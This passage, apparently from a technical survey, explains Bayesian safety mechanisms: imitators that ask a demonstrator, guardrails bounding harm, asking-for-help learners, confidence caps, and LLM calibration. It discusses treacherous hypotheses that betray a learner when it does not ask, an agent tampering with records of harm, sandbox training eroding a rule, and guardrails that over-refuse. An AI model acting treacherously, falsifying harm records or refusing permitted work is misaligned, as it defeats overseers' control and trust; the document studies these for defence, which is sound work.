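
1. It ranks the hypotheses by credence and keeps each one whose credence is at least α times the combined credence of itself and all those ranked above it.
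2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives that action, and takes the action with that probability.
3. If the kept hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the agent asks the demonstrator to choose, and it updates its credences on the answer.

As long as the truth is among the kept hypotheses, the agent never does anything on its own that the demonstrator would never do.

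The coin example from the first section shows how the threshold works. Suppose the demonstrator turns right 60% of the time and left 40%, while the imitator starts out 99.9999% sure that the percentages are reversed. With α at 10⁻⁸, the imitator keeps both hypotheses. The lowest probability either hypothesis gives each turn is 0.4, so the imitator acts alone in 80% of rounds and asks the demonstrator in the other 20%. It stops asking when its credence in the wrong hypothesis falls below 10⁻⁸, which requires 80 more answers of "right" than "left". On average, that takes 400 questions over 2,000 rounds. Until then, the imitator turns left 48% of the time instead of the demonstrator's 40%.

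If α were 10⁻⁵ instead, the true hypothesis would fall below the threshold from the start, because its credence is only 10⁻⁶. The imitator would keep only the wrong hypothesis, so it would never ask the demonstrator. Since it learns only from the demonstrator's answers, it would never discover its error.

Even a low threshold leaves some risk that early answers mislead the imitator. With α at 10⁻⁸, the imitator drops the true hypothesis and permanently stops asking if "left" ever leads by 12 answers, which happens with probability (2/3)¹², or 0.8%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in general, the probability of never dropping the true hypothesis is at least 1 − α/w, which is 99% here.

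They also limit how much the imitator asks. If θₜ is the probability that it asks in round t, and there are |A| possible actions, then

$$\mathbf{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\;\le\;\frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

Because the bound applies to the cubes of the probabilities, it allows infinitely many questions. An imitator that asks with probability 1/√t in round t never stops asking, and it asks roughly 2,000 questions in the first million rounds, yet the cubes add up to only about 2.6. Still, the bound implies that the number of questions over T rounds grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the share of rounds in which the imitator asks shrinks over time.

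The bound grows rapidly as w, the truth's prior weight, falls. Because α has to be well below w, the bound is in effect proportional to 1/w⁴. With two actions and α set at w/100, it is about 5×10¹⁹ when w is one in a thousand and 5×10³¹ when w is one in a million. Over the same range, the halving learner's bound rises only from 9 mistakes to 19. Cohen and colleagues call their bound's dependence on w a weakness and do not know whether a better proof could remove it.

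In their simulation, the imitator did far better than the theorem guarantees. It stood in for a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, and it had about half a million hypotheses about how the agent chooses. A client would leave after strong evidence that the choices did not match the client's tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 rounds each, no client left, and the imitator asked an average of 487 times, or for about 4% of the clients' requests. The theorem's limit for this case is about 2×10⁵⁰ if the hypotheses start with equal weight.

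The imitator is meant to keep disasters as rare as they would be under the demonstrator. As long as the imitator still keeps the true hypothesis, its probability of any action, including actions it gets by asking the demonstrator, is at most 1+θ times the demonstrator's. This small excess can compound over many rounds. If θ is 1% for 1,000 rounds, an event can become up to 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times as likely. A disaster with odds of one in a billion under the demonstrator could then have odds of one in 48,000. Cohen and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability of any event, but the limit falls very slowly as the event gets rarer under the demonstrator, roughly with a power of the logarithm of its rarity.

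### A bound on harm

An imitator can do only what its demonstrator might do. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use the same threshold to check actions that another system proposes. Their *guardrail* estimates the probability of harm under each kept hypothesis and rejects the action if the highest estimate exceeds a set limit.

This is safe only if the guardrail has kept the true hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, the credence in the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior weight, w. The proof uses the inverse of that credence, as Liu and Li's analysis of Thompson sampling does. When the data come from the true hypothesis, this inverse never rises on average. It starts at 1/w and is never negative, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/(δw) is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues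 compare the inverse to a share price that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a 1% chance of rising a hundredfold, a buyer who waited for that and then sold would make money on average.

So if α is below δw, with probability at least 1−δ the guardrail never underestimates the true probability of harm for any action in any round. The observations don't have to be independent, and the world can change over time, provided the true hypothesis describes how it changes.

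Suppose an agent is 99.9999% sure that an action is harmless, but the true hypothesis, which has a prior weight of one in a million, gives the action a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A Bayes mixture puts the risk at three in ten million, and almost any limit would allow the action. If δ is 1%, the agent's credence in the true hypothesis probably never falls below 10⁻⁸, so α can be 9×10⁻⁹. The guardrail then estimates the risk at 30% or more and blocks the action, and with a probability of at least 99% it keeps doing so however long it runs.

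If the favoured hypothesis is true, the guardrail blocks a harmless action until the other hypothesis falls below the threshold. If the evidence comes from tosses of the 0.6/0.4 coin, this takes 60 tosses on average, or 175 if δ is one in a million. The delay grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. But if the agent could get evidence only by taking the action, the guardrail would block the action forever.

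When there are many hypotheses, one of them may predict harm from almost any action. Bengio and colleagues tested this with a ten-armed bandit that explodes if a single reward is too high. The agent considered 1,024 possible rules for the rewards and had at most 25 turns. Over 10,000 episodes, the guardrail with a very low α rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often died. With α between these extremes, the guardrail performed about as well as one that used the average risk. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems.

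The limit on each action's risk also has to account for the number of actions. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, an agent would die 93% of the time over 25 actions, even if the guardrail's estimate of each risk were exact.

The guardrail might also stop agents from tampering with records of harm. Suppose one hypothesis predicts actual harm and another predicts recorded harm. No data can distinguish them while the records are accurate, but the first false record would count as evidence against the hypothesis about actual harm. Until then, a guardrail with a low enough α probably keeps both hypotheses. It can therefore block the first attempt at tampering if tampering is harmful under the hypothesis about actual harm.

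### Keep asking, or risk catastrophe

The imitator and the guardrail both need a good estimate of w and must compute credences over a huge list of hypotheses. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes an agent that needs to do neither. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the right action. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent's overall chance of survival is the product of these probabilities across rounds. The agent never sees the probabilities, so it can learn only by asking.

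Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor questions at a rate that falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in a long enough run, even if the mentor would be perfectly safe. For example, suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and an adversary divides this range into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions, chosen at random, is safe. The other's risk of catastrophe rises from zero at the section's edges to one in 20,000 in the middle.

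If the agent has a million rounds and asks 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections never get a question, and it can only guess in those. It therefore chooses the wrong action about 450,000 times. Each mistake carries an average risk of only one in 40,000, but together they reduce the agent's chance of surviving to about e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000.

Plaut and colleagues then prove that both the extra risk and the share of questions can approach zero as the planned run gets longer. This requires two conditions:

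- The mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. The class must have a finite Littlestone's dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the adversary cannot concentrate the inputs too narrowly.
- What the agent learns from one input carries over to similar ones. If it copies the mentor's action from another input, the added risk is at most proportional to the distance between the two.

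The example with sections meets the second condition but not the first, because longer runs allow the adversary to use more and more sections.

The agent that achieves this uses Hedge, a relative of weighted majority, and updates it by asking a mentor at random times. It also asks whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the action that Hedge now recommends. The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the questions about unfamiliar inputs limit how dangerous each mistake can be. An agent with nearly all its weight on one wrong policy still asks about unfamiliar inputs, because the second rule depends on distance, not credence.

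The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of input features grows. With n numerical features, the extra risk of catastrophe over T rounds is on the order of T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions is on the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithms. Over a million rounds, leaving out constant factors, the extra risk is about 1% with one feature and 50% with ten, and the number of questions rises from about 100,000 to 720,000.

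### Irreversible changes

In that model, the agent tries only to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends it to an agent that also seeks rewards and whose actions can permanently change its situation. The "Heaven or Hell" problem illustrates the difficulty. One of two untried actions leads to high rewards forever, and the other leads to low rewards forever. The agent has only one chance to choose, and it cannot tell which action is which without help.

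The agent and the mentor start in the same state, and each faces the results of its own actions. The test is how their total rewards compare. This is stricter than a common alternative, which requires only that the agent do as well as possible from whatever state it ends up in. An agent in "Hell" meets that weaker standard whatever it does, because every action there is equally bad.

Under the same kind of conditions as before, the agent's shortfall in reward and its number of questions are both on the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so as a share of the run, both approach zero as the run gets longer. The key step in the proof is to show that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in every environment of the earlier kind also earns nearly as much as the mentor here. Again ignoring constants, in a million rounds (T = 1,000,000) the agent asks about 32,000 questions with one feature (n =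 1) and more than 500,000 with ten.

The agent also has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. If the agent mistakes an unfamiliar situation for a familiar one, it acts without asking, just as the imitator does when its threshold excludes the true hypothesis.

### Caution without a mentor

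*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that has nobody to ask. The agent chooses between doing nothing, which always earns zero, and following an existing policy. The policy can earn at most 1 in a round but can lose any amount. It works well on familiar inputs, and its reward changes gradually as inputs become less familiar. Unlike a KWIK learner, this agent learns nothing when it abstains.

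Many bandit algorithms begin by trying every action once. Liaw and Plaut show that this first try can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough and the loss grows with unfamiliarity. They also show that caution can't always succeed. If every input is extremely unfamiliar, the agent can't find out whether the policy would work without risking a huge loss, but if it always abstains, it may miss a reward in every round.

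The algorithm always abstains on unfamiliar inputs, meaning those more than about ln T from the most familiar point (13.8 for a million rounds). It divides the other inputs into small regions and follows the policy in each region until the results show that the policy does harm there. If the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the average regret per round approaches zero as T grows.

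The agent can make mistakes this way because the distance limit keeps each loss small compared with what the agent can earn over the whole run. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no loss in their model is absolutely irreparable, because a long enough run can make up for any loss. Their result doesn't cover an agent whose first serious mistake ends the run.

### Is the truth's prior weight large enough?

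The imitator is safe only if α is below w, and w could be extremely small. If an accurate model of a person takes a trillion bits to write down, a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit gives that model a weight of 2^(−10¹²). In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 online discussion of the imitator, Christiano and Cohen disagreed about how serious this problem is.

Christiano described a hard case with N equally likely hypotheses and N decisions. In one decision, every hypothesis except the true one supports the same catastrophic action. In each of the others, all the hypotheses except a single false one support the right action. The learner sees a split of N−1 to 1 every time, so it can't tell which decision is dangerous and has to ask about all N. That is 1/w questions, where w = 1/N is the prior probability of the true hypothesis. A learner that followed the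 majority would make only one mistake, which would be to take the catastrophic action.

Cohen accepted the example but thought it unrealistic as a description of the whole run. Early on, most hypotheses that start with more weight than the truth are bad at predicting, and many are wrong about the same observation. Each answer therefore rules out a large share of them, so the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. Cohen was not convinced that this phase ever ends. If it does, the remaining hypotheses are those that can predict well but sometimes choose not to. The relevant quantity is then the weight of these "treacherous" hypotheses relative to the truth, rather than w.

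Another participant, apparently Kosoy, proposed an algorithm that makes the two phases precise. In it, ε is an upper limit on the combined prior weight of all the malign hypotheses, and δ is a lower limit on the truth's prior weight (not the failure probability of the harm bound). The algorithm assumes that both limits are known, that there are two possible actions and that no hypothesis involves chance. It discards every hypothesis with a prior weight below δ. In each round, it adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that favour each action. It takes the action with the larger total if that total leads by more than ε or if all the surviving hypotheses agree, and otherwise it asks.

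A lead of more than ε means that the same side would win even without the malign hypotheses. While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, the algorithm asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer removes about half of that weight. This takes about log(1/ε) questions. After that, each answer removes at least one hypothesis, and about ε/δ of them are left. The total is on the order of

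$$\log\frac1\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

If ε is one in a thousand and δ is one in a million, that is about 10 plus 1,000 questions. The previous section's enumeration algorithm might need 999,999 questions for a list of a million hypotheses.

Christiano agreed that this settled the number of questions when the person being imitated acts without randomness. With randomness, he expected the second term to be closer to ε²/δ². He still gave a significant probability to ε/δ being 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would mean over 10³⁰ questions. For models of a trillion bits, this would happen if the honest model were just 100 bits longer than a treacherous one, a difference of one part in ten billion.

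Cohen's best guess was that the honest model is the shorter one. A treacherous model has to work out the right answer and also decide when to give a wrong one, so the part that works out the right answer should be shorter than the whole. Christiano replied that a part can be longer than the whole, since a short program can generate a long one and run it. A treacherous model might include a compact method for finding the honest model.

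Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about whether treacherous models would betray the learner at different times. One answer rules out every model that errs in that round, so the learner needs many questions only if the errors are spread out. Cohen argued that no model gains by choosing a less valuable moment to use up the learner's questions for the benefit of other models. Christiano replied that if the learner can ask a billion questions and faces a billion competent treacherous models, some of them will find a good opportunity to betray it when it doesn't ask.

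The discussion narrowed the question from the size of w to the size of ε/δ but did not settle it. Both positions depend on guesses about the lengths of programs that nobody has written. Kosoy suggested changing the prior so that malign simulation hypotheses lose their advantage, and thought most flaws in a prior would affect ε and δ about equally. Christiano worried that an attacker could exploit any remaining gap.

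Christiano also doubted that practical systems could use the algorithm. He expected efficient systems to resemble MAP predictors and run only one hypothesis most of the time. A system that had to run every hypothesis to notice disagreement might need ε/δ times as much computation.

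## Should an agent's confidence be capped?

The imitator and the guardrail of the previous section keep unlikely hypotheses in use but leave the agent's credences as they are. A more direct remedy is to stop any credence from getting too close to 1. An agent with such a cap recovers quickly when a belief is wrong or out of date. But if the belief is a correct rule, such as never to share a certain document, the cap may leave the agent with a small, permanent chance of breaking it. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, work out when this makes near-certainty worth having.

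### Confidence earned under old conditions

In the first section's example, a learner watches 1,000 tosses of a coin that favours tails. If the coin then changes to favour heads, the learner needs about 1,000 more tosses to get back to even odds. Until then it predicts tails, and it makes about 200 more wrong predictions than a learner that knew of the change.

The learner's only error was to assign zero probability to such a change. The recovery time is still the log-odds divided by D, but the log-odds now grow in proportion to the length of the stable period. After a million tosses of the old coin, recovery would take about a million more tosses.

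### Fixed share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, proposed a remedy called *fixed share*. After each ordinary update, every hypothesis gives up a small fraction H of its weight, and the algorithm divides that weight equally among the other hypotheses. With two hypotheses, a credence c becomes

$$c' = (1-H)\,c + H\,(1-c).$$

The resulting credence can never exceed 1−H, so the log-odds can never exceed ln((1−H)/H). With H = 0.001, credence is capped at 99.9%, or log-odds of 6.9 nats. Instead of 1,000 tosses, the coin learner then needs at most about 85 on average to change its mind. It usually needs only about half that, because the algorithm keeps returning weight as the new evidence comes in.

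People seem to limit their confidence in a similar way. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* derives the best way to weigh evidence when its source may change, and finds that strong beliefs should level off instead of growing with every observation. People's decisions in two tasks were consistent with this. *Pupil diameter encodes the idiosyncratic, cognitive complexity of belief updating* fits the same rule to people's guesses about which of two sources will produce the next tone, and uses the fit to estimate how often each person expects the source to switch.

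*Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2008) shows that fixed share is ordinary Bayesian updating with a different prior. The learner gives credences to whole sequences of hypotheses, rather than to single hypotheses, and the best hypothesis in a sequence changes with a fixed probability each round. This prior determines how much log loss the cap adds. With a share of 0.001, each round without a change adds −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats, and each change adds 6.9 nats.

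A larger share speeds up recovery but increases the running loss. A share of 0.01 cuts the longest recovery to about 57 tosses but raises that loss tenfold. A share of one in a million adds almost no loss and still limits recovery to about 170 tosses. Koolen and de Rooij point out that the best share equals the actual rate of change, which the learner rarely knows in advance. A variant called universal share learns the rate as it goes. It adds only about 11 bits of loss over a million rounds, but its computing time grows with the square of the number of rounds. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026) argues that no single fixed rule is likely to suit every kind of change.

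The cap also causes mistakes. If the coin never changes, a learner with a share of 0.001 still occasionally favors the wrong hypothesis after a streak of misleading tosses. It makes the worse call in roughly one round in a hundred, however many rounds it plays, while the uncapped learner eventually stops making the worse call. Like the mistake-driven learner, the capped learner gives up lasting accuracy for the ability to revise its beliefs.

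Fixed share can also lead an agent to retry an option it has rejected, though it was not designed for this. The agent allows for the possibility that the world has changed, so it has a reason to check again. The two-armed agent of an earlier section avoided the better arm forever, because the arm it chose gave it no evidence about the other. Under fixed share, a credence that receives no evidence drifts back towards one half. With a share of 0.001, if an agent starts out 99.9999% sure that the second arm is worse, its confidence falls below the 80% threshold after about 255 rounds and it tries that arm. If the second arm is worse, the agent repeats this test about every 255 rounds and loses 0.1 each time.

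### The catch-up phenomenon

Confidence earned through good predictions can do harm even when nothing in the world changes. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) compares two models that predict the text of Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time. The simple model uses only the previous character, and the complex one uses the previous two. The complex model predicts poorly at first because it has many more probabilities to estimate. After about 100,000 characters it predicts better than the simple model, but by then its total loss is 40,000 bits higher.

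A Bayes mixture of the two weights them by their whole record, so it keeps following the simple model until the complex one has made up all 40,000 bits, at about character 310,000. For some 210,000 characters before that, the mixture follows the worse predictor because of a lead that the simple model built up under conditions that no longer hold. Van Erven and colleagues call this the *catch-up phenomenon*.

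Their remedy, the *switch distribution*, is also a prior over sequences of models. Unlike fixed share, it makes switches less likely as the data accumulate and gives positive weight to the possibility that switching stops for good. The switch distribution begins to follow the complex model on the novel almost as soon as that model predicts better. Blier, Wolinski and Ollivier (2018), in *Learning with Random Learning Rates*, later used it to average copies of a neural network's output layer that learn at different speeds, because it reacts quickly when a different copy becomes the best.

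Koolen and de Rooij's loss bound for the switch distribution depends on when the last switch happens, not on how long the run continues afterwards. The table uses their results to compare three learners that start with equal credences. It gives each learner's extra log loss, in nats, over a million tosses of the coin, relative to a forecaster that always knows the coin's current bias. The figures for fixed share and the switch distribution are upper limits.

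| Learner | No change | One change, halfway | A change every 1,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayes mixture | 0.7 | about 40,000 | about 40,000 |
| Fixed share of 0.001 | 1,001 | 1,008 | 7,900 |
| Switch distribution | 1.4 | 29 | 14,200 |

A single change halfway through adds as much to the ordinary mixture's loss as 999 changes do, because in both cases the mixture follows the wrong hypothesis for about half of the run. When changes are rare, the switch distribution has far lower loss than fixed share. Its confidence has no permanent cap, but it grows only with the logarithm of time, so recovering from a change never takes as long as the stable period before it. When changes are frequent and the learner knows their rate, fixed share has the better guarantee.

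### The Bayesian reply

Some Bayesians told van Erven and colleagues that the catch-up phenomenon is a case of "garbage in, garbage out". A Bayes mixture represents definite beliefs about the data, and under those beliefs, any other predictor has a probability of at most 2^(−k) of beating the mixture by k bits. The switch distribution beat it by about 40,000 bits, which should have had a probability of at most 2^(−40,000). Someone who really held those beliefs should have bet almost anything against this happening. On this view, the result shows that the models or the prior were wrong, and the statistician should replace them and keep using Bayes' rule.

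Van Erven and colleagues agree that the models were wrong, since nobody wrote the novel by drawing text characters at random. They reply that correct priors may be impossible to obtain and that people have to work with imperfect models all the time. It then makes sense to treat each model as a way of predicting rather than as a hypothesis that might be true, and to use whichever predicts best at the moment.

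The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both remedies are Bayesian. Van Erven and colleagues say that the switch distribution amounts to a special kind of prior. A Bayesian who suspects that the best hypothesis may change can adopt such a prior and needs no separate cap, because allowing for change already limits confidence. The coin learner got into trouble because it was completely certain that the coin would stay the same.

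### Whether real data reward switching

A cap on confidence helps only if the best hypothesis changes over time, which happens in some real datasets and not in others. In *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026), several forecasters predict how many hard drives of each model will fail per quarter or per year. An ordinary Bayes mixture finished about 3 log units behind the best single forecaster. Learners with fixed share beat that forecaster by 394 to 420 log units in the quarterly test and by 518 to 527 in the yearly test, for every share of at least 1 divided by the number of rounds.

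*Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time* (2026) reports the opposite on four other real data streams, where no adaptive method, including fixed share with a share of 0.02, beat the best fixed forecaster. Switching had almost nothing to offer on these streams. Even a forecaster that knew the best moments for up to three switches would have reduced its loss by at most 0.0014 per round, compared with 0.284 on an artificial stream built to reward switching. Anyone with past data can calculate this possible reduction before choosing a method, so it is a better guide than a general preference for open-mindedness.

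How an agent forgets also matters. *Empirical Comparison of Forgetting Mechanisms for UCB-based Algorithms* (2025) tests two methods in simulated bandit problems. The one that used only a window of recent observations adapted quickly after each change, while the one that gradually discounted old observations kept losing at a steady rate even when nothing changed. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), an AI agent uses fixed share to follow teammates who may change strategy partway through a task, a problem that suits the method well.

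### When slow reversal is a protection

In the cases so far, the new evidence was right and the old belief was out of date. Brennan and colleagues consider cases in which the new evidence is misleading. Their model follows a group of many copies of an AI agent, which they call a lineage. In each generation, all copies face the same situation and choose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. The environment then rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Only the copies that chose that action reproduce.

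Under this form of selection, a lineage grows fastest if it takes each action as often as the environment rewards it. Suppose the environment rewards the task 80% of the time. A copy that always does the task has the best individual chance of reward, but a lineage of such copies dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule instead. A lineage that sends 80% of its copies to the task and 20% to the rule survives either outcome.

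The agent learns how often to take the task action by counting. If a situation has come up n times and the environment rewarded the task k times, the share of copies that do the task is

$$f=\frac{\alpha+k}{\alpha+\beta+n},$$

where α and β describe the prior. They act like α imaginary past rewards for the task and β for the rule. With α = β = 1, the prior is uniform, meaning that it treats all reward frequencies as equally likely. A large β makes the agent reluctant to break the rule and slow to change, and an infinite β is an absolute ban.

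Suppose humans have rewarded an agent for following the rule in all 100 of its encounters with a situation. The developer then trains the agent in a sandbox, a test environment that rewards only completed tasks. With a uniform prior, it takes 100 sandbox encounters before half of the agent's copies break the rule. As with the coin learner, reversal takes as long as the original learning, but here the delay protects a rule worth keeping. An agent that moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new outcome reverses within seven sandbox encounters, however long humans trained it. Its limited memory works like a cap on its confidence, so the rule loses this protection too.

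The protection is weaker against single violations. After 100 encounters with humans, an evaluator who checks one copy per sandbox encounter will probably see a violation within 12 sandbox encounters. After 1,000 encounters with humans, that number rises only to 37, while full reversal takes 1,000 sandbox encounters. The chance of a violation grows a little with each sandbox encounter, and these small chances add up long before most copies have changed.

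Brennan and colleagues found a similar pattern in small neural networks. A network that kept training on its whole history broke the rule 12% of the time after 21 sandbox encounters per situation. Networks that trained only on the newest observation broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four encounters. Brennan and colleagues do not claim that large language models work the same way, and they propose an experiment to find out.

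### What a stronger prior gains and loses

Suppose humans never reward breaking the rule. Brennan and colleagues prove that, for any finite β, the expected number of violations in J encounters is about α ln(1 + J/(α+β)). This number grows without limit as J increases, but for a fixed J it shrinks towards zero as β grows. Over 139 encounters, a checked copy breaks the rule 4.5 times on average with a uniform prior and 0.014 times when β is 10,000.

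If the rule is mistaken and humans reward the task in 5% of cases, the agent should do the task 5% of the time. Regret in this model is the growth rate that the lineage loses by acting differently, and it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true reward frequencies and the frequencies of the agent's actions. After any fixed number of encounters, the expected regret grows without limit as β increases. An absolute ban fails completely at the first exception, because no copy has taken the rewarded action. That exception comes after 20 encounters on average.

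| Prior | Rule right: violations per checked copy in 139 encounters | Rule right: chance that none of 100 copies violates | Rule wrong: regret after 100 encounters, in nats | Rule wrong: chance that a group of 100 copies survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, β = 1 | 4.52 | below 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.92 |
| β = 100 | 0.87 | below 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.31 |
| β = 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.001 |
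| β = 1,000,000 | 0.00014 | 0.986 | 0.41 | 0.001 |
| Absolute ban | 0 | 1 | fails at first exception | 0.001 |
| 99.9% on the exact rule, the rest uniform | 0.00099 | 0.91 | 0.008 | 0.005 |

The regret grows without limit, but slowly, as the first section described. When the exception rate is 5%, making β a hundred times larger adds at most about 0.23 nats. The time needed to correct the error grows much faster, in proportion to β. With β at 10,000, the agent needs about 10,000 encounters before it does the task even half as often as it should.

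In theory, an agent whose prior has any finite β survives a mistaken rule, because the model assumes an unlimited number of copies, some of which always take the rare action. With only 100 copies, a strong prior usually means that no copy is taking the rare action when the first exception arrives. The last column of the table therefore shows almost no difference between a very strong prior and a ban.

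### Certainty about an exact rule

The agent in the last row of the table gives 99.9% credence to the exact statement that humans *never* reward breaking the rule (a *point mass*) and spreads the other 0.1% evenly over all possible reward frequencies. At the first encounter, its chance of breaking the rule is one in 2,000. An agent with a single prior and a β of about 2,000 is equally unlikely to break it at first, but the two learn very differently.

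If the rule is right, each encounter without an exception is evidence for the exact rule over the alternatives. The mixed agent's chance of a violation after n encounters therefore falls roughly in proportion to 1/n², and its expected violations over an unlimited run total about 0.001. For the agent with the single strong prior, the chance falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/(2,000+n). Its expected violations reach 0.067 after 139 encounters and never stop growing.

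If the rule is wrong, a single exception refutes the exact statement because it allows none, as in mistake-bound theory. The mixed agent is then left with its uniform prior. If the first exception comes at the 20th encounter, the mixed agent will do the task with 9% probability at the next one, compared with 0.1% for the agent with the strong prior. That agent's large β allows for exceptions from the start, so it treats each one as a rare event it already expected.

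The mixed agent is therefore both safer when the rule is right and faster to learn when it is wrong. But one misleading observation can also lead it to reject the exact rule. After 100 encounters with humans, only 100 sandbox encounters are needed to reverse the mixed agent, compared with about 10,100 for an agent with a β of 10,000. The mixed agent also has to get through the first exception, where 100 copies that nearly all refuse the task have at least a 96% chance of failing.

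### How much depends on all-or-nothing selection

The result that bans are fatal depends on the assumption that a copy leaves no successors if it refuses a task that the environment would have rewarded. Real operators seldom discard an assistant over one wrong refusal. Brennan and colleagues relax this assumption in an appendix. If copies that break the rule still leave no successors, always obeying it is the best policy under their formula whenever a copy that wrongly refuses keeps at least a fraction p of its successors, where p is how often humans reward the task. With exceptions in 5% of cases, a ban goes from certain failure to the best possible policy if a wrongly refusing copy keeps just 5% of its successors.

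The assumption that all copies face the same outcome also matters. If each copy serves a different user and the users judge independently, a large lineage does best when every copy takes the action that is more often right. If exceptions make up 5% of cases, that again means always obeying the rule.

Milder selection also lets an agent remain uncertain without acting on its doubt. Under all-or-nothing selection, the lineage does best by breaking the rule as often as it believes humans would reward it, so any remaining doubt produces violations. When refusal preserves half of a copy's successors, the agent should always obey as long as it estimates that humans reward the task at most half the time, even while it keeps revising that estimate. After 100 encounters with humans, such an agent does not break the rule in its first 100 sandbox encounters, whereas an agent that matches its rate of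 violations to its estimate will probably break it within 12. A cap on the agent's credence then causes no extra violations unless it pushes the estimate above one half.

### What decides between a cap and a ban

Where doubt leads to violations, the choice between a uniform prior and a ban depends partly on how likely the rule is to be wrong. This example assumes a group of 100 copies over 139 encounters, where a violation harms only the copy that commits it. If the rule is right, a uniform prior leads to about 450 violations and a ban to none. If the rule is wrong in 5% of cases, the ban almost certainly loses the whole group, while the uniform prior loses it 8% of the time. If losing the group is as bad as 10,000 violations, the ban is better only when the chance that the rule is wrong is below about 5%. If it is as bad as 100,000 violations, that threshold drops to about 0.5%.

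A rule can also hold for a long time and then stop holding. An agent that began with a uniform prior and has met 1,000 cases without an exception does the task only about once in 1,000 times, which makes it nearly as rigid as an agent with a ban. If exceptions start to occur, there is a 90% chance that all 100 copies refuse at the first one. Brennan and colleagues accept that a learner with limited memory does better when human judgments change, but such a learner has to keep returning to humans because a short time in a sandbox can undo what it learned.

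If one violation ends the whole deployment, even a small permanent doubt about the rule is too risky. Suppose a cap leaves each of 100 copies with a 0.1% chance of breaking the rule at every encounter. The chance that no copy breaks it over 139 encounters each is about one in a million. A ban on breaking the rule avoids this risk if the rule is right. If the rule is wrong and wrong refusals are also fatal, no policy in the model is sure to survive. The model gives the agent only two actions, and Brennan and colleagues note that asking for clarification or deferring to a person could change this trade-off. A cautious learner that can ask a person may learn of an exception without first breaking the rule.

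## How well large models' confidence matches their accuracy

The problems in the earlier sections specified each learner's credences. A large language model, which learns to predict text from a huge body of examples, has no visible list of hypotheses, so researchers must measure its confidence in its answers. They can ask it to state a percentage, or read the probability it gives to the words of its answer. They can also ask it whether the answer is true and take its probability of "True", or repeat the question and count how often the answers agree. Each method measures confidence in a single answer, which is not quite a credence in a hypothesis, but it shows whether a model can be nearly certain and wrong.

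Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, rewarding right answers but not accurate confidence. They then tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It got 5% right, and its stated confidence averaged about 99%.

### What calibration error measures

A well-calibrated model is right in 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other level. To measure how far a model falls short, researchers sort its answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The *calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

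$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\big|,$$

where n is the total number of answers and nₘ the number in bin m. If a model claims 99% on every answer and is right 90% of the time, its calibration error is 9 percentage points.

A model can have a low average calibration error and still make a few very confident errors. Suppose it gives 9,900 answers at 85% confidence and gets 85% of them right, but gives another 100 at 99.99% confidence and gets them all wrong. Its calibration error is only 1 point, lower than almost every result in this section.

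Calibration error also barely distinguishes between high credences. If the model that is right 90% of the time claims 99.9999% instead of 99%, its calibration error rises from 9 points to 10, while its log-odds triple from 4.6 nats to 13.8. Very high confidence is also hard to check. Showing with 95% confidence that a model is wrong at most 1% of the time takes about 300 answers without an error, and showing that it is wrong at most once in a million times takes about three million.

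A model can even have low calibration error when its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If it gets 80% of questions right and gives 80% confidence for every answer, its calibration error is zero. With one training method that Finlay and colleagues tested, calibration error on new mathematics problems was 2.3 points, but a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one only 51% of the time, about as often as by chance.

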